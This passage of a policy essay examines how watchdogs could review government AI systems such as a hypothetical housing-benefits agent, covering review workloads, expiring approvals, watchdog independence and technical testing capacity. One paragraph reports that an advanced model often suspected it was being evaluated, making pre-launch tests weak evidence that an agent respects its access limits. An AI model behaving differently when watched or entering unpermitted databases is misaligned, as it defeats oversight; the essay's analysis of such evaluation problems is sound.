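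The test has to count changed outcomes, not only refusals. If the old and new versions each refuse 100 of the same 1,000 applicants, the refusal rate is unchanged, but 30 of the people refused might be different. Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so the agency should first run the old version twice to see how often its answers differ. Closed files will not contain next year's unusual cases, so a rise in successful appeals should also trigger a review, even if nothing has been updated.

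If the housing agency decides which group a change belongs in, it can play down its own updates, much as American agencies reclassified some of their high-impact uses. The French rule is better because CNCTR hears about every change and classifies it itself.

### How many reviews this would mean

Suppose a watchdog is responsible for 400 government AI systems, slightly fewer than the 445 uses that American agencies classed as high-impact in 2025. If each system is updated six times a year, reviewing every update would mean 2,400 reviews a year. If only one update in ten is material, reviewing just those would reduce the number to 240.

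Neither number looks alarming beside TIB's 4,615, but an AI watchdog's work would be very different. If a full-time post provides about 200 working days a year, TIB spends roughly five hours of staff time on each request. It can work that fast because two services send it requests in a familiar form, about powers it has reviewed many times, and it always applies the same five tests. Many requests are also renewals. The services learn what TIB expects, whereas an AI watchdog would receive requests from dozens of agencies, many of them submitting their first system.

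A model update is also harder to judge than a request to tap a phone. For a tap, TIB can read what the service wants to do and decide whether the law allows it. An accurate description of a model update may still leave out what matters most, how the new version treats applicants. Somebody has to run tests and read the results before the legal review can begin.

CNCTR does both kinds of work. According to CNCTR (2025), a review of its first decade, the commission issued 447 unfavourable opinions in 2025, or 0.4% of requests, which implies about 110,000 requests for surveillance techniques of every kind. Its 22 staff could have spent only about 20 minutes on each request, even if they had done nothing else. By contrast, CNCTR works intermittently on an algorithm for 18 months before launch. The six algorithms now running need 18 renewals a year in total. CNCTR's president told Jourda that the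 commission was already at the limit of its capacity and that more algorithms would make this worse.

An AI watchdog's work would fall somewhere between those extremes. At TIB's cost of about €142,000 per post, a €50,000 first review would take about 70 working days. Reviewing an update should take much less time, since the reviewer already knows the system. If it took ten days, 240 reviews would need 12 people and 2,400 would need 120. Reading short notices of all 2,400 updates, at half an hour each, would take less than one person-year. So the French arrangement, in which the watchdog is notified of every update and examines a few, costs hardly more than letting the agencies decide which updates to send.

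The number of reviews depends heavily on the guess that one update in ten is material. If three in ten were, the watchdog would need 36 people. Suppliers could help by publishing what they changed, and agencies by bundling several updates into one, although that would delay useful fixes.

Reviewing existing systems for the first time would be harder than keeping up with later changes. First reviews of all 400 systems, at 70 days each, would take 140 people a year, or 28 people five years. The Dutch government gave CTIVD new duties before CTIVD had the rooms and staff for them, and the services could not fully use their new powers in the meantime. A government that passed a clearance law without a phased start would risk the same result, with lawful AI systems delayed until enough reviewers were hired.

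### Approvals that expire or carry conditions

Approvals that expire make a watchdog less dependent on spotting which updates matter. TIB's approvals usually last three months, after which the service has to show again that it needs the power. TIB has reviewed some operations every three months for years. Mackenzie-Gray Scott's proposed sunset clauses would apply the same idea to high-risk government AI.

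An expiry date lets the reviewer catch changes that nobody reported and examine results. A service asking TIB for a renewal must state what the earlier use produced. TIB has used this information to question cable interception, in which the services collect internet traffic in bulk. In 2025 the services intercepted at more points and assigned more people to the data, but TIB still saw little useful intelligence for so large an intrusion. TIB now considers those results when it judges whether a renewal is proportionate, whereas before the first interception it could only have weighed the services' expectations.

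For the housing agent, a first renewal two months after launch, as in France, would let the watchdog look at about 33,000 real decisions. It could check how many refusals caseworkers or courts had overturned, and whether some applicants, such as those with poor Dutch or Portuguese, did worse than others. After that, a yearly renewal would probably be enough. Yearly renewals of 400 systems, at three days each, would need another six people. With the 12 who examined material updates and the one who read notices, the watchdog would have about 19 staff, a few more than TIB. Renewing every approval every three months, as TIB does, would need 24 people for the renewals alone.

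The weakness of an expiry date is that refusing a renewal stops something people have come to depend on. TIB faced this problem in 2025, when a service applied under the Temporary Act to extend an operation that had run for years. TIB expected to find the request unlawful, but worried that the operation would have to stop during an appeal. It suggested that the service submit the same operation under the ordinary law, and approved that request immediately. This solution was lawful and probably sensible, but it also suggests how reluctant a watchdog can be to interrupt a running operation, even when it has a veto and a legal reason to use it.

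The pressure would be greater with benefits, because applicants would miss their rent if the agent stopped. When an approval expires, the agency should therefore switch to a fallback agreed in advance. It might go back to the last approved version, or have caseworkers make the decisions while the agent keeps drafting them. The first option requires the old version to be available and the second requires enough caseworkers, so the watchdog should make this a condition of the first approval. Finland's tax administration had no such fallback, which is why its automated assessments continued after the Deputy Ombudsman's criticism.

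Other conditions can reduce the number of reviews. A watchdog could clear the housing agent for claims up to a set sum, with every refusal going to a caseworker. It could also let the agency change models as long as the new one passes the test on closed files. The EU's AI Act treats high-risk systems that continue to learn in use in a similar way. Changes that the supplier planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment. An approval of this kind covers a range of permitted changes, and the watchdog has to review the system again only when the agency wants to go outside that range.

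TIB does something like this on a small scale when it approves a request but adds remarks about points the service should watch. CTIVD can then check during the operation whether the service stays within the rules, and the Temporary Act lets the two bodies share what they find about operations under it. Without a supervisor like CTIVD, checking whether the agency met the conditions would depend on its own reports.

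Parliament can also put an expiry date on the legal power instead of on each system. The Dutch Temporary Act ends after four years. The French bill would let the services use algorithms for purposes other than terrorism only until July 2029, and the government would have to report to parliament six months before then. A housing statute could similarly allow automated decisions for three years and require a report six months before the end. This would add no work for the watchdog, and the agency would have a reason to collect evidence that the agent treats applicants lawfully, since it would need that evidence to get the law renewed.

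## Whether watchdogs stay independent when they say no

A watchdog that refuses to renew the housing agent's approval makes trouble for a minister, and ministers often have some influence over who runs the watchdog, what it can spend and which law governs it. If its head expects to be punished for refusing, the watchdog may not use even a strong legal power. Most of the evidence on this concerns audit offices, because international bodies survey them regularly.

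### Independence on paper

The usual standard is INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence*, adopted in 2007, where SAI stands for supreme audit institution, the formal name for an audit office. Its eight principles require a legal framework that works in practice, a head with secure tenure and legal immunity for official acts, a broad mandate and unrestricted access to information. An audit office also needs the right and the duty to report, the freedom to decide what its reports contain and when to publish them, a way to follow up its recommendations, and control of its own money and staff. INTOSAI acknowledged that no audit office met every detailed provision. A watchdog reviewing the housing agent would need access to the model's instructions, test results and logs, some of which the supplier holds.

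World Bank staff use standards like these to rate each country on ten indicators, giving one point for meeting the criteria and half a point for partly meeting them. The World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions Independence Index 2021 Global Synthesis Report* (2021) covered 118 countries. The average score was about 7 out of 10, with two countries getting full marks and 29 scoring 5.5 or less. Audit offices did best on the freedom to choose the scope of their audits (0.86) and worst on financial autonomy (0.49), staffing (0.50) and open appointment of the head (0.58). So most offices can choose what to audit, but somebody else often controls their money and staff.

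A second round in 2023 covered 120 countries. The World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026) summarises the results without giving scores and reports the same weaknesses in funding and staffing. El-Chami, in *Perspectives from the World Bank on SAI Independence through the Independence Index*, sees some progress on transparency and operational autonomy.

### Independence in practice

INTOSAI's development arm, the IDI, surveys audit offices about their own independence. The 166 offices in its 2023 survey scored an average of 73 out of 100, according to OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026). Among offices that also took part in 2020, the score fell by one point, the third fall in a row. One point could be noise, but some of the answers changed much more. The share of offices that said they had full access to the information they needed fell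 from 70% in 2017 to 46% in 2023. The average share of reports that offices published fell from 77% to 69% in three years.

Audit offices face open interference less often than administrative pressure. Only 10% of their heads reported undue interference in their work, but 44% of offices reported interference in their budget process, and 74% must submit their budgets through the finance ministry, which they also audit. *Scanning Supreme Audit Institutions Independence* calls such pressure indirect interference and argues that it deserves more attention.

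OECD/IDI also asked 50 offices what strengthened or weakened their independence. Informal factors, which include trust and working relationships, made up 58% of those that strengthened it, while legal factors made up 57% of those that weakened it. The offices seem to see the law as a common source of trouble and their standing with others as the better protection.

The World Bank relies on documents and professional judgement, and the IDI relies on what the offices report. A head who owes the job to a minister and never displeases that minister has no interference to report. Neither score records what a government did after its auditor refused something, and that can be learned only from individual cases.

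### The Messina bridge

Italy's government wants to build a €13.5 billion bridge between Sicily and the mainland. In August 2025 a committee of ministers called CIPESS approved the final design. Its resolution could not take effect unless the Corte dei conti registered it, and on 29 October the court refused.

In *Lo schema di decreto-legge per il Ponte sullo Stretto e le infrastrutture*, the jurist Foà (2026) sets out the court's objections to the bridge project. The ministry had not asked the transport regulator about the tolls. Ministers had claimed an overriding public interest to get past a negative environmental assessment, but the report they relied on was undated and unsigned. The government had also revived a 2006 contract that lapsed in 2012. That contract assumed some private finance, whereas the state would now pay for everything, and the court concluded that EU law required a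 new tender.

Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni called the refusal part of an "intolerable intrusiveness" and said the best response was two reforms then before the Senate, one of the judiciary and one of the court itself. Matteo Salvini, the infrastructure minister, said the decision looked political. Elly Schlein, who leads the largest opposition party, replied that the government wanted a free hand and wanted to put itself above the constitution, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ponte sullo Stretto, the government* (2025) reported.

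The court's review covers only legality, so the ministers would have had a strong case if it had judged whether Italy needs a bridge. Most of its objections were plainly legal. Its doubts about the traffic forecasts came closer to judging the project's merits, though the law requires the project to be financially sound.

The refusal did not cause the reform of the court, since the lower house was already debating the bill on 7 April 2025, more than six months earlier, according to the Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025). The bill became law on 7 January 2026. Besides making the court's silence count as approval, it defines gross negligence more narrowly and limits what a negligent official must repay to 30% of the loss and at most two years' pay. According to its title in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, it also authorises the government to reorganise the court by decree. Supporters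 say that officials who fear personal ruin put off signing anything, while critics say that the court can no longer make careless officials pay for the harm they do. The court kept its power to refuse registration and gained more contracts to review in advance, so the reform mainly weakened its ability to hold officials liable afterwards.

A draft emergency decree that circulated in January 2026 was a more direct response to the refusal. It would have let the court examine only the new CIPESS resolution, without the documents behind it, which contained several of the faults the court had found. According to Foà, the draft would also have extended a shield against liability for those working on the bridge and made the head of the bridge company a government commissioner.

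The text the cabinet approved in early February had no such limits on the court, as L'Indipendente's *Il governo ci riprova* (2026) reported. Salvini said that no such rule had ever existed and that it would have been illegal. That is hard to reconcile with the passages Foà quotes, unless Salvini meant that the government never adopted them. According to a dossier from Italy's Senate, the stated purpose of the final decree was to comply with the court's rulings. The decree also moved €2.8 billion of the bridge's funding from 2026–2029 to the early 2030s.

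The refusal still stood in early October 2026, more than eleven months later, although the cabinet could have overridden it. The government instead restarted the procedure almost from the beginning, according to Il Post's *Cosa si sa dell'indagine sulle autorizzazioni al ponte sullo Stretto* (2026). Foà thinks an override would have exposed ministers to claims for loss of public money, which may explain why they didn't use it. In September 2026 Salvini expected the court's new ruling in October or November, according to NT+ Edilizia & Territorio's *Ponte Stretto, Salvini* (2026). In October Pietro Ciucci, the head of the bridge company, told Calabrò that the project now met all the court's findings (*Ponte sullo Stretto, Ciucci a StrettoWeb*, 2026). Foà doubts that paperwork can make up for the lack of a tender.

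### The American dismissals

On 24 January 2025, four days after taking office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email. Inspectors general audit and investigate a department from inside it, so they are not strictly legality watchdogs, and their findings are advisory. But Congress had given them a safeguard that many legality watchdogs would like. Since 2022, the president has had to give Congress 30 days' notice of each removal, with detailed reasons for that case. Trump gave no such notice, and the emails mentioned only changing priorities.

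Eight of the inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that their dismissals had broken the law, but she declined to reinstate them because the law allowed the president to dismiss them again after giving 30 days' notice.

Trump removed so many inspectors general so early that the firings are hard to call retaliation for particular findings. Ronald Reagan also dismissed the inspectors general he inherited in 1981 and later rehired some of them. Still, anyone who takes the job now knows that the notice rule offers little protection, which could make them more careful about what they publish.

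The Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), is much better protected. The president appoints the Comptroller General to a single 15-year term, with the Senate's consent, after a congressional commission suggests names. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General.

In 2025 the GAO found in several decisions that the administration had unlawfully withheld money Congress had appropriated. Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, could have sued to get the money released but did not. The White House budget office rejected the findings, and House Republicans proposed cutting the GAO's budget by almost half. In November, Congress kept it at about $812 million. Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, a senior GAO official, became acting head. The president whose administration the GAO ruled against nominates the next permanent head.

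That protection limits the Comptroller General's powers. Because Congress can remove the Comptroller General, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the office may not exercise executive power. Stopping an agency from launching software would probably count as executive power. So an American watchdog would struggle to have both a veto over the housing agent and protection from the president.

### Does a veto attract more retaliation?

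There are too few cases to tell whether watchdogs stay independent after they say no, and in two of the clearest, governments had mixed motives for curbing the watchdog. Portugal's court lost most of its prior review in 2026, but the government's complaint was mainly about delay. Italy's reform came before the refusal that ministers later used to justify it. Dutch ministers can now appeal decisions by the commission that clears intelligence operations, a fairly mild consequence, and the appeals have already corrected one mistake.

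Advisory bodies fared no better in the United States, where the president dismissed inspectors general and the House tried to halve the GAO's budget. Governments seem to change the law when a watchdog has a veto and target its staff or budget when it doesn't, perhaps because a veto belongs to the office and remains after an auditor is dismissed.

Defenders of vetoes sometimes reply that an advisory watchdog is safe only because the government can ignore it. Robodebt fits this claim well, because officials could cite the Ombudsman's report in the scheme's defence and had no reason to attack the office. But the claim cannot explain the American cases, or Finland, where the Deputy Ombudsman's advisory finding against the tax administration led to a new statute without any obvious reprisal. Advice can cause problems for a government when the adviser sees the files and publishes what is in them.

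The political damage from a finding is probably what provokes ministers, and a veto usually does more damage. Timing matters too. Finland's chancellor asks for corrections before ministers decide, so a ministry can fix a faulty paper without anybody noticing. The Italian court ruled after ministers had publicly promised the bridge for years. A minister would lose very little if a watchdog told the housing agency during planning that its plan was unlawful, but would have to explain a public defeat if the watchdog refused approval a week before a launch the minister had already announced.

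Early and quiet objections have a drawback, though, because outsiders cannot see whether the watchdog made any.

### When a watchdog says yes too easily

A watchdog can also be too close to the government it checks. France's surveillance commission helps engineers design the algorithms it later examines, and it objected to only 0.4% of all requests in 2025. The low rate may mean that the intelligence services have learned what the commission will accept, or that the commission has come to share their views, but the rate alone doesn't show which.

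The bridge case also raises the possibility that a watchdog's members could be swayed by the promise of a job after they retire. In June 2026 prosecutors in Rome were investigating three people over an alleged attempt to sway the Corte dei conti. They suspect that a builder and a politician from Salvini's party who sat on the bridge company's board pressed the court's then deputy president for confidential information and a favourable ruling. In return, prosecutors say, the two promised to help him get a public post after he retired, according to Il Post. The allegations are unproven, and the court refused registration anyway, perhaps partly because a panel made the decision. But secure tenure doesn't protect against this kind of pressure, because the reward would come after the tenure ends.

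A watchdog can also approve a plan without examining it, even when nobody acts improperly. In Italy, the rule that the court's silence protects officials also covers opinions that regions and municipalities request on EU recovery fund projects, according to a note by the fire service, Vigili del Fuoco (2026). A mayor could therefore get legal protection for a plan that no magistrate had examined.

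For AI systems, I'd expect this kind of empty approval to be the commoner problem.

A reviewer with forty files to get through can read the housing agency's documents, find nothing wrong and sign without ever seeing a refusal letter. The minister can then tell parliament that an independent body cleared the system.

A partial remedy is for the watchdog to publish what it did and did not examine. If the approval of the housing agent stated that the reviewers had read the contract and the impact assessment but had tested no decisions, it would be much harder to pass off as a full clearance. A second body could also recheck a small sample of approvals each year. Rechecking 20, at ten working days each, would take about one full-time post.

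### Which safeguards help

Every safeguard has a way round it, and some of the ways round are easier than others.

| Safeguard | What it helps with | How a government can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by parliament | A minister cannot install an ally alone | A governing majority can, unless the vote needs opposition support |
| One long term, with removal only for serious misconduct | The head does not need to please anybody to be reappointed | Leave the post vacant, or offer a good job afterwards |
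| Budget set by parliament | The finance ministry cannot quietly punish a refusal | The majority can cut the budget openly |
| Published reasons | Outsiders can check whether a refusal was about law | Attack the decision before the reasons appear |
| Appeal to a court | Ministers have a lawful way to fight a refusal | Appeal often, so that the watchdog becomes cautious |
| Silence does not count as approval | Starving the watchdog of staff brings no clearances | Exempt the systems from review |

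Appointment by parliament is often a weak safeguard of independence. The World Bank found that in several countries without an open competition, the majority or ruling party in effect chose the head of the audit office alone. In Finland, the president appoints the chancellor, who sits with the government every week, yet his office still finds fault with about a fifth of the papers it examines. Requiring a two-thirds vote would protect independence more than parliamentary appointment alone, although it can leave the post empty when the parties disagree.

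Budgets matter more for a small AI watchdog than for a large audit office. At the Dutch commission's cost per post, 19 staff would cost about €2.7 million a year. Halving that would save the treasury almost nothing but badly disrupt the review schedule. If systems were approved by default when the watchdog missed its deadline, the cut would also let many through. If agencies had to wait for an answer, the government would be delaying its own projects, as the Dutch government did when it left its intelligence supervisor short of staff. A middle option would let agencies launch after the deadline without legal protection, but a determined minister might accept that risk.

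Published reasons work best when they come with the decision. The Italian court filed its reasons on 27 November, according to Giustizia Insieme's *Il ponte sullo stretto* (2025), four weeks after it announced the refusal. In those weeks, ministers could call the decision political before anyone could check the full reasoning. The delay was probably unavoidable for such a large file, but a watchdog that refuses the housing agent could wait to announce its decision until its reasons are ready.

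A right of appeal may protect the watchdog as much as the government. Foà explains that a refusal by the Italian court cannot itself be challenged before a judge. Ministers who thought the court was wrong could comply, override it or change the law, and a draft decree to narrow its powers appeared within three months. If it could appeal, a government that sincerely believes the watchdog has misread a statute could argue the point without attacking the institution. Watchdogs should also be able to go to court over interference with their work. According to OECD/IDI, only 43% of audit offices can take interference to a supreme court or its equivalent. The court also needs the power to restore people to office, because the American inspectors general won their argument but did not get their jobs back.

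A rule against taking government jobs for some years after leaving a watchdog would address the kind of promise alleged in Rome. It would probably need to include a decent pension, or few good candidates would apply.

The hardest thing to guard against is a government that leaves the watchdog alone while sending it fewer cases. Portugal did this openly, by a vote in parliament, but a department could do it to an AI watchdog by calling its own systems low-risk. Chile's comptroller has a useful defence because it decides which kinds of act are exempt from its review. An AI watchdog with that power could require review of every system that drafts benefit decisions, and a government that disliked the rule would have to change the statute in public.

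## Whether watchdogs can understand and test advanced AI

A watchdog with a veto and a secure budget could still approve the housing agent without understanding it. The watchdog's lawyers can interpret statutes and contracts, but few have had to judge whether a language model treats applicants lawfully. Some of the information they need is in the agency's files, but someone has to run the system and examine its outputs to get the rest.

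### What a reviewer has to establish

| What the reviewer must establish | Can documents settle it? | What testing adds |
|---|---|---|
| The legal basis for using the system | Usually | Little, unless the system does more than the agency described |
| What the system decides | Partly | How often caseworkers change its drafts |
| Whether the agency can give the real reasons | No | Whether the outcome changes when the stated reason no longer applies |
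| How often it is wrong, and for whom | No | Error rates for each group of applicants |
| Who can override it | Only on paper | Whether caseworkers notice wrong drafts |
| What the supplier may change | Mostly | Whether the agency is running the version in its file |

Documents are most useful for checking the legal basis, which was the main problem in nearly all the cases that watchdogs and courts have examined. The contract should also set how much notice the supplier gives of a change and how long the old version stays available.

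Reviewers will find it harder to tell from a file what the system decides. If caseworkers sign 99 of every 100 drafts unchanged, the agent is in effect deciding, even if the agency calls it a drafting tool. A caseworker who approves 300 letters a day has about a minute and a half for each. During a trial on closed cases, the reviewer could slip in some wrong drafts and count how many the caseworkers catch.

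The reasons an agent gives for its decisions need a different test. Suppose the agent refuses a claim and tells the applicant by letter that their income is too high. The tester lowers the income below the limit, changes nothing else and runs the claim again. If the agent refuses it again and cites a new reason, the original letter was at best incomplete.

Error rates take the most work, partly because a single accuracy figure can mislead. If 1% of the 200,000 claims hid income and the agent correctly classified 95% of both honest and dishonest claims, it would catch 1,900 dishonest claims and wrongly flag 9,900 honest ones. More than four in five of the people it flagged would be innocent. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports performance claims that did not hold up under this kind of analysis. It draws on a decade of evaluations by Eticas, an organisation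 that audits algorithms, mostly in poorer countries. It also reports patterns of bias that persisted after developers had removed demographic data from the training data, so a reviewer cannot rule out discrimination by checking that nobody entered the applicants' ethnicity.

To distinguish a 2% error rate in one group from a 4% rate in another with the usual statistical confidence, a tester needs about 1,100 files from each group. An experienced caseworker who had to decide all 2,200 again, at half an hour each, would need nearly 150 days, about twice the 70 days that a €50,000 first review would pay for. A faster method is to re-examine only the files where the agent disagrees with the original decision. If they disagree on 5% of files, this takes little more than a week, but it misses every case that the agent and the original caseworker both got wrong.

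These tests also depend on records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an auditable system as one whose documents, data and logs are good enough for an outsider to assess it, and notes that developers often treat documentation as optional and time-consuming. The reviewer should therefore check before launch that the agent will log each draft, the version that wrote it and any change a caseworker makes, since nobody can recover that information later if it isn't logged.

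### What audit offices have managed

European audit offices began preparing to audit AI before they had many systems to examine. In November 2020 the offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from data (AI Standards Hub, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, 2020). Public auditors had little guidance until then, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. The German audit office's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* describes the guidance as a working tool with a catalogue of audit questions, based on pilot audits, scientific findings and the five offices' experience with ordinary software projects. British auditors were not yet seeing many machine-learning models in decision-making but expected to see more, according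 to the National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models*.

The Netherlands Court of Audit has probably gone furthest in using such methods. In 2021 it drew up its own framework, which covers simple rule-based software as well as machine learning. INTOSAI Journal's *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* describes the framework as multidisciplinary because it covers management and privacy as well as models and data. The next year the Court applied it to nine government algorithms, and six failed to meet basic requirements (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). The auditors also warned about switching software off. When the Social Insurance Bank, a Dutch benefits agency, stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets,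 its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Norway's auditors have since drawn on both the joint guidance and the Dutch framework. The Office of the Auditor General of Norway's *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI* includes questions that auditors can ask without technical training, such as whether the agency reassesses an algorithm's risks at fixed intervals.

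In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 organisations to find out how much AI the central government had. All of them replied, according to the full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. They listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use. The court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) adds that 167 were still experiments and that the organisations had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of the systems. Only 5% of the systems, about 22, were in the government's public algorithm register.

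Most organisations placed their systems in the lowest risk class of the EU's AI Act, which brings no extra duties. The auditors concluded that the lack of extra duties gave organisations an incentive to rate systems low. One organisation admitted that it expected to reclassify some systems when it did the actual classification, according to slides by van Noordt (2024), who worked on the survey. However, van Noordt reported that most of the systems did not directly affect citizens or businesses, so many of the missing assessments may have concerned harmless tools.

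In the newest account of the Dutch audits, published in the ECA Journal (2026) by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit office, van Noordt and two colleagues write that the Netherlands Court of Audit has examined algorithms as part of its annual financial audit since 2023. The court still finds biased outcomes, data leaks and unauthorised access, although some algorithms have proper controls. In one case, an outside firm built a tool to help road inspectors, and the department had no way to monitor its performance. The inspectors hardly used it because they trusted their own experience.

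An auditor can find many of these faults without examining the model itself. If a department has no monitoring figures, for example, that is a serious finding whatever the software does. But the Dutch office looked at a sample of existing systems and could publish criticism at its own pace. A clearing body would have to examine every system sent to it, meet a deadline for each, and also look for faults that are harder to find.

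The Dutch auditors say that the work needs teams with combined knowledge of governance, data, models, privacy rules and IT. It is unclear how many audit offices could assemble such a team. In a recent survey of chief information officers, only 20% of the offices said they had actively built AI into their own audit work, according to Alvar Nõuakas of Estonia's National Audit Office, who works with a network of 46 European audit offices. The survey covered auditors' use of AI rather than their ability to audit it, but an office whose staff never use AI will probably find it harder to test. Eleven audit offices from around the world launched an online course on auditing public-sector AI in March 2026, which should help a little.

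### An ombudsman and a welfare tool

Ombudsmen have less experience with algorithms than audit offices do, and a Dutch study suggests how they might struggle. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers in an unnamed city decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. People wrote Avola's rules from the statute and legal experts checked them, so it should be much easier to review than a language model. Eight people took part, including four from the municipality and two from a municipal ombudsman's office.

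The city's public register of algorithms has an entry for Avola that lists the data and legal articles the tool uses. The entry's only information on risk is that officials had completed a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment. Participants could not tell who did the assessments, what they found or whether they still applied to the current version.

The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment. It mentioned "legal tests" before deployment but did not describe them. Officials had not tracked error figures, and had written that errors happened but were so marginal "that no number can be attached to it". A member of the city's staff told the researchers that the city lacked the expertise or resources to do the assessment properly.

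De Troya and colleagues then worked through an imaginary complaint. A database holds outdated information about an applicant, so Avola wrongly recommends a refusal, and the caseworker does not notice. The applicant complains to the ombudsman, who asks how Avola applies the law and receives the fundamental rights assessment. The ombudsman cannot use that document to check the rules and may be unable to answer the complaint.

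This was a thought experiment with a small group, and a real ombudsman could look beyond the assessment. Dutch municipal ombudsmen have a mandate to investigate, and the municipality must cooperate. The supplier might also have had better test results that the city never copied into its file. But if nobody recorded the errors, the ombudsman cannot get the figures by demanding them.

The ombudsman's staff contributed least when participants drew maps of how the city runs and oversees Avola. One of them said their work was more about "the human interest" than about systems. But one of them also raised the possibility of outdated records, which became the starting point for the imaginary complaint. A reviewer who thinks first about the applicant may look for problems that a software tester would not.

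There seems to be no survey of how many technical staff ombudsmen employ or how much they spend on AI. The NSW Ombudsman commissioned university researchers to run a voluntary survey of automated systems. Some officials thought that publishing even a system's name might create a security risk.

Worldwide figures are only slightly more informative. Adams and colleagues found independent oversight bodies in 28 countries, though their recommendations give the number as 29. They found systems for monitoring and evaluation in 22 countries. A country counts as having an oversight body even if that body has never tested an algorithm.

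### What advanced models add

A lawyer with access to Avola's rules could compare them with the statute line by line, but the housing agent has no such rules. How it applies the agency's instructions depends on training done at another company.

The agency can learn a lot by sending the agent test claims, and for most legal questions the reply letters matter more than the model's inner workings. But the agency cannot see the training data, the supplier's own test results or the changes planned for the next version. Many public bodies are in the same position. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, mapped their AI systems in 2025 and found 186 in use or planned. Most institutions relied on external off-the-shelf tools.

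A refusal of access can end a review. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that matches people's records in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access and published its method and human rights findings instead. Technical examinations ordered by a court in Buenos Aires showed that officials had used the city's facial-recognition system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives that the law allowed. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe both cases. The Argentine case suggests that a watchdog with the power to demand records could also find a plain breach of the law in a complicated system. The EU's AI Act will give some watchdogs a route to suppliers' documents and, through another authority, to technical tests.

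*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for outside checks on the companies that build the most advanced models. At the lowest level, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. The paper is about safety and security, so a legality watchdog would not always need as much certainty. It would still have to take the supplier's word on some points, such as whether an update changed how the model treats people who write in a second language.

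They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and treat it as lapsed when those conditions change. A clearance for the housing agent could name the model version, the agency's instructions and the databases the agent may read, so that everybody would know when the clearance no longer applied.

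Testing before launch is also less reliable when the model can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a recent advanced model usually considered that it might be under evaluation. That test concerned the model's general conduct, and there is no particular reason to think a model would calculate housing support differently because it suspected a test. But good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence that an agent will respect its limits, for example by staying out of databases it has no permission to use.

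The agency could make the test more realistic by running the agent in the background. The agent would process each day's new applications while caseworkers decided them as usual, and nobody would send its drafts. This would not count as a launch, because the agent would affect no one. The watchdog could then compare the drafts with the caseworkers' decisions on current claims, including types of case missing from last year's files. After launch, it could check a sample of real letters against the same standard, and a gap between the two results would be a reason to pause and investigate.

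### Where the skills and access could come from

A watchdog could appoint its own technical experts, as the Dutch commission that clears intelligence operations has done with one of its members. At that commission's cost per post, three experts would cost about €430,000 a year. They would know which records to ask for and could recognise a poor test, which is most of what the ombudsman in the Avola scenario lacked. But three people could not run the tests for 400 systems. They might also fall behind on new models, because they would spend all year reading other people's test results.

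Watchdog staff could use AI to do more. Estonia's audit office has tested it for sorting government orders by type, with near-perfect accuracy, and a watchdog might use it to read thousands of refusal letters and pick out unusual ones. Caputo expects general-purpose AI to let overseers query large records much more cheaply than they can now. At least five European audit offices run downloadable models on their own secure systems, so they don't have to send confidential files to a supplier. A watchdog would be sensible to check the housing agent with a different model from the one the agent uses, because the same model might miss its own mistakes. Jorg Petrovič, who leads on AI at the European Court of Auditors, points out that the same prompt may give a different result after a model update, so auditors should record the exact version they used.

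Hired evaluators bring more skill to a single review. A British government study in 2024 identified 524 firms that sell AI assurance, of which 84 specialise in it. These firms may have conflicts of interest, since large audit firms now help clients adopt AI as well as govern it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. If the watchdog chose and paid the evaluator, the agency and supplier would lose much of their influence over the evaluator.

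The contract also has to specify who can publish the findings. Eticas audited a Latin American child-welfare system that scored 3.9 million children, and found that in practice it mostly detected poverty. It delivered the report in March 2020, but nobody released it. Its later audit of a national job-matching algorithm also went unpublished. A watchdog that hired evaluators could avoid this by reserving the right to publish. It would also need a law giving those evaluators the same right of access that it has.

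Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that evaluators are scarce, at least in poorer countries, because too few audits are required and paid for. If they are right, a clearance law would create some of the expertise it needs, though not immediately, which is another reason to phase in the reviews.

A shared national test team would avoid much repetition. If 400 government systems each received four new model versions a year, testing them separately would take 1,600 tests. If those systems shared ten models, one team could test each new version once, which would take 40 tests, and give the results to every watchdog. Watchdogs would still have to test how each agency used the model.

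Some countries have AI safety institutes that test advanced models, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard doubt that they suit this purpose. They write that the average institute has a budget of US$10 million and a few dozen staff, and that the institutes' mandates do not cover systems already in use. A government would have to widen the mandate and fund the extra work, or the benefits tests would lose out to research on more dramatic risks.

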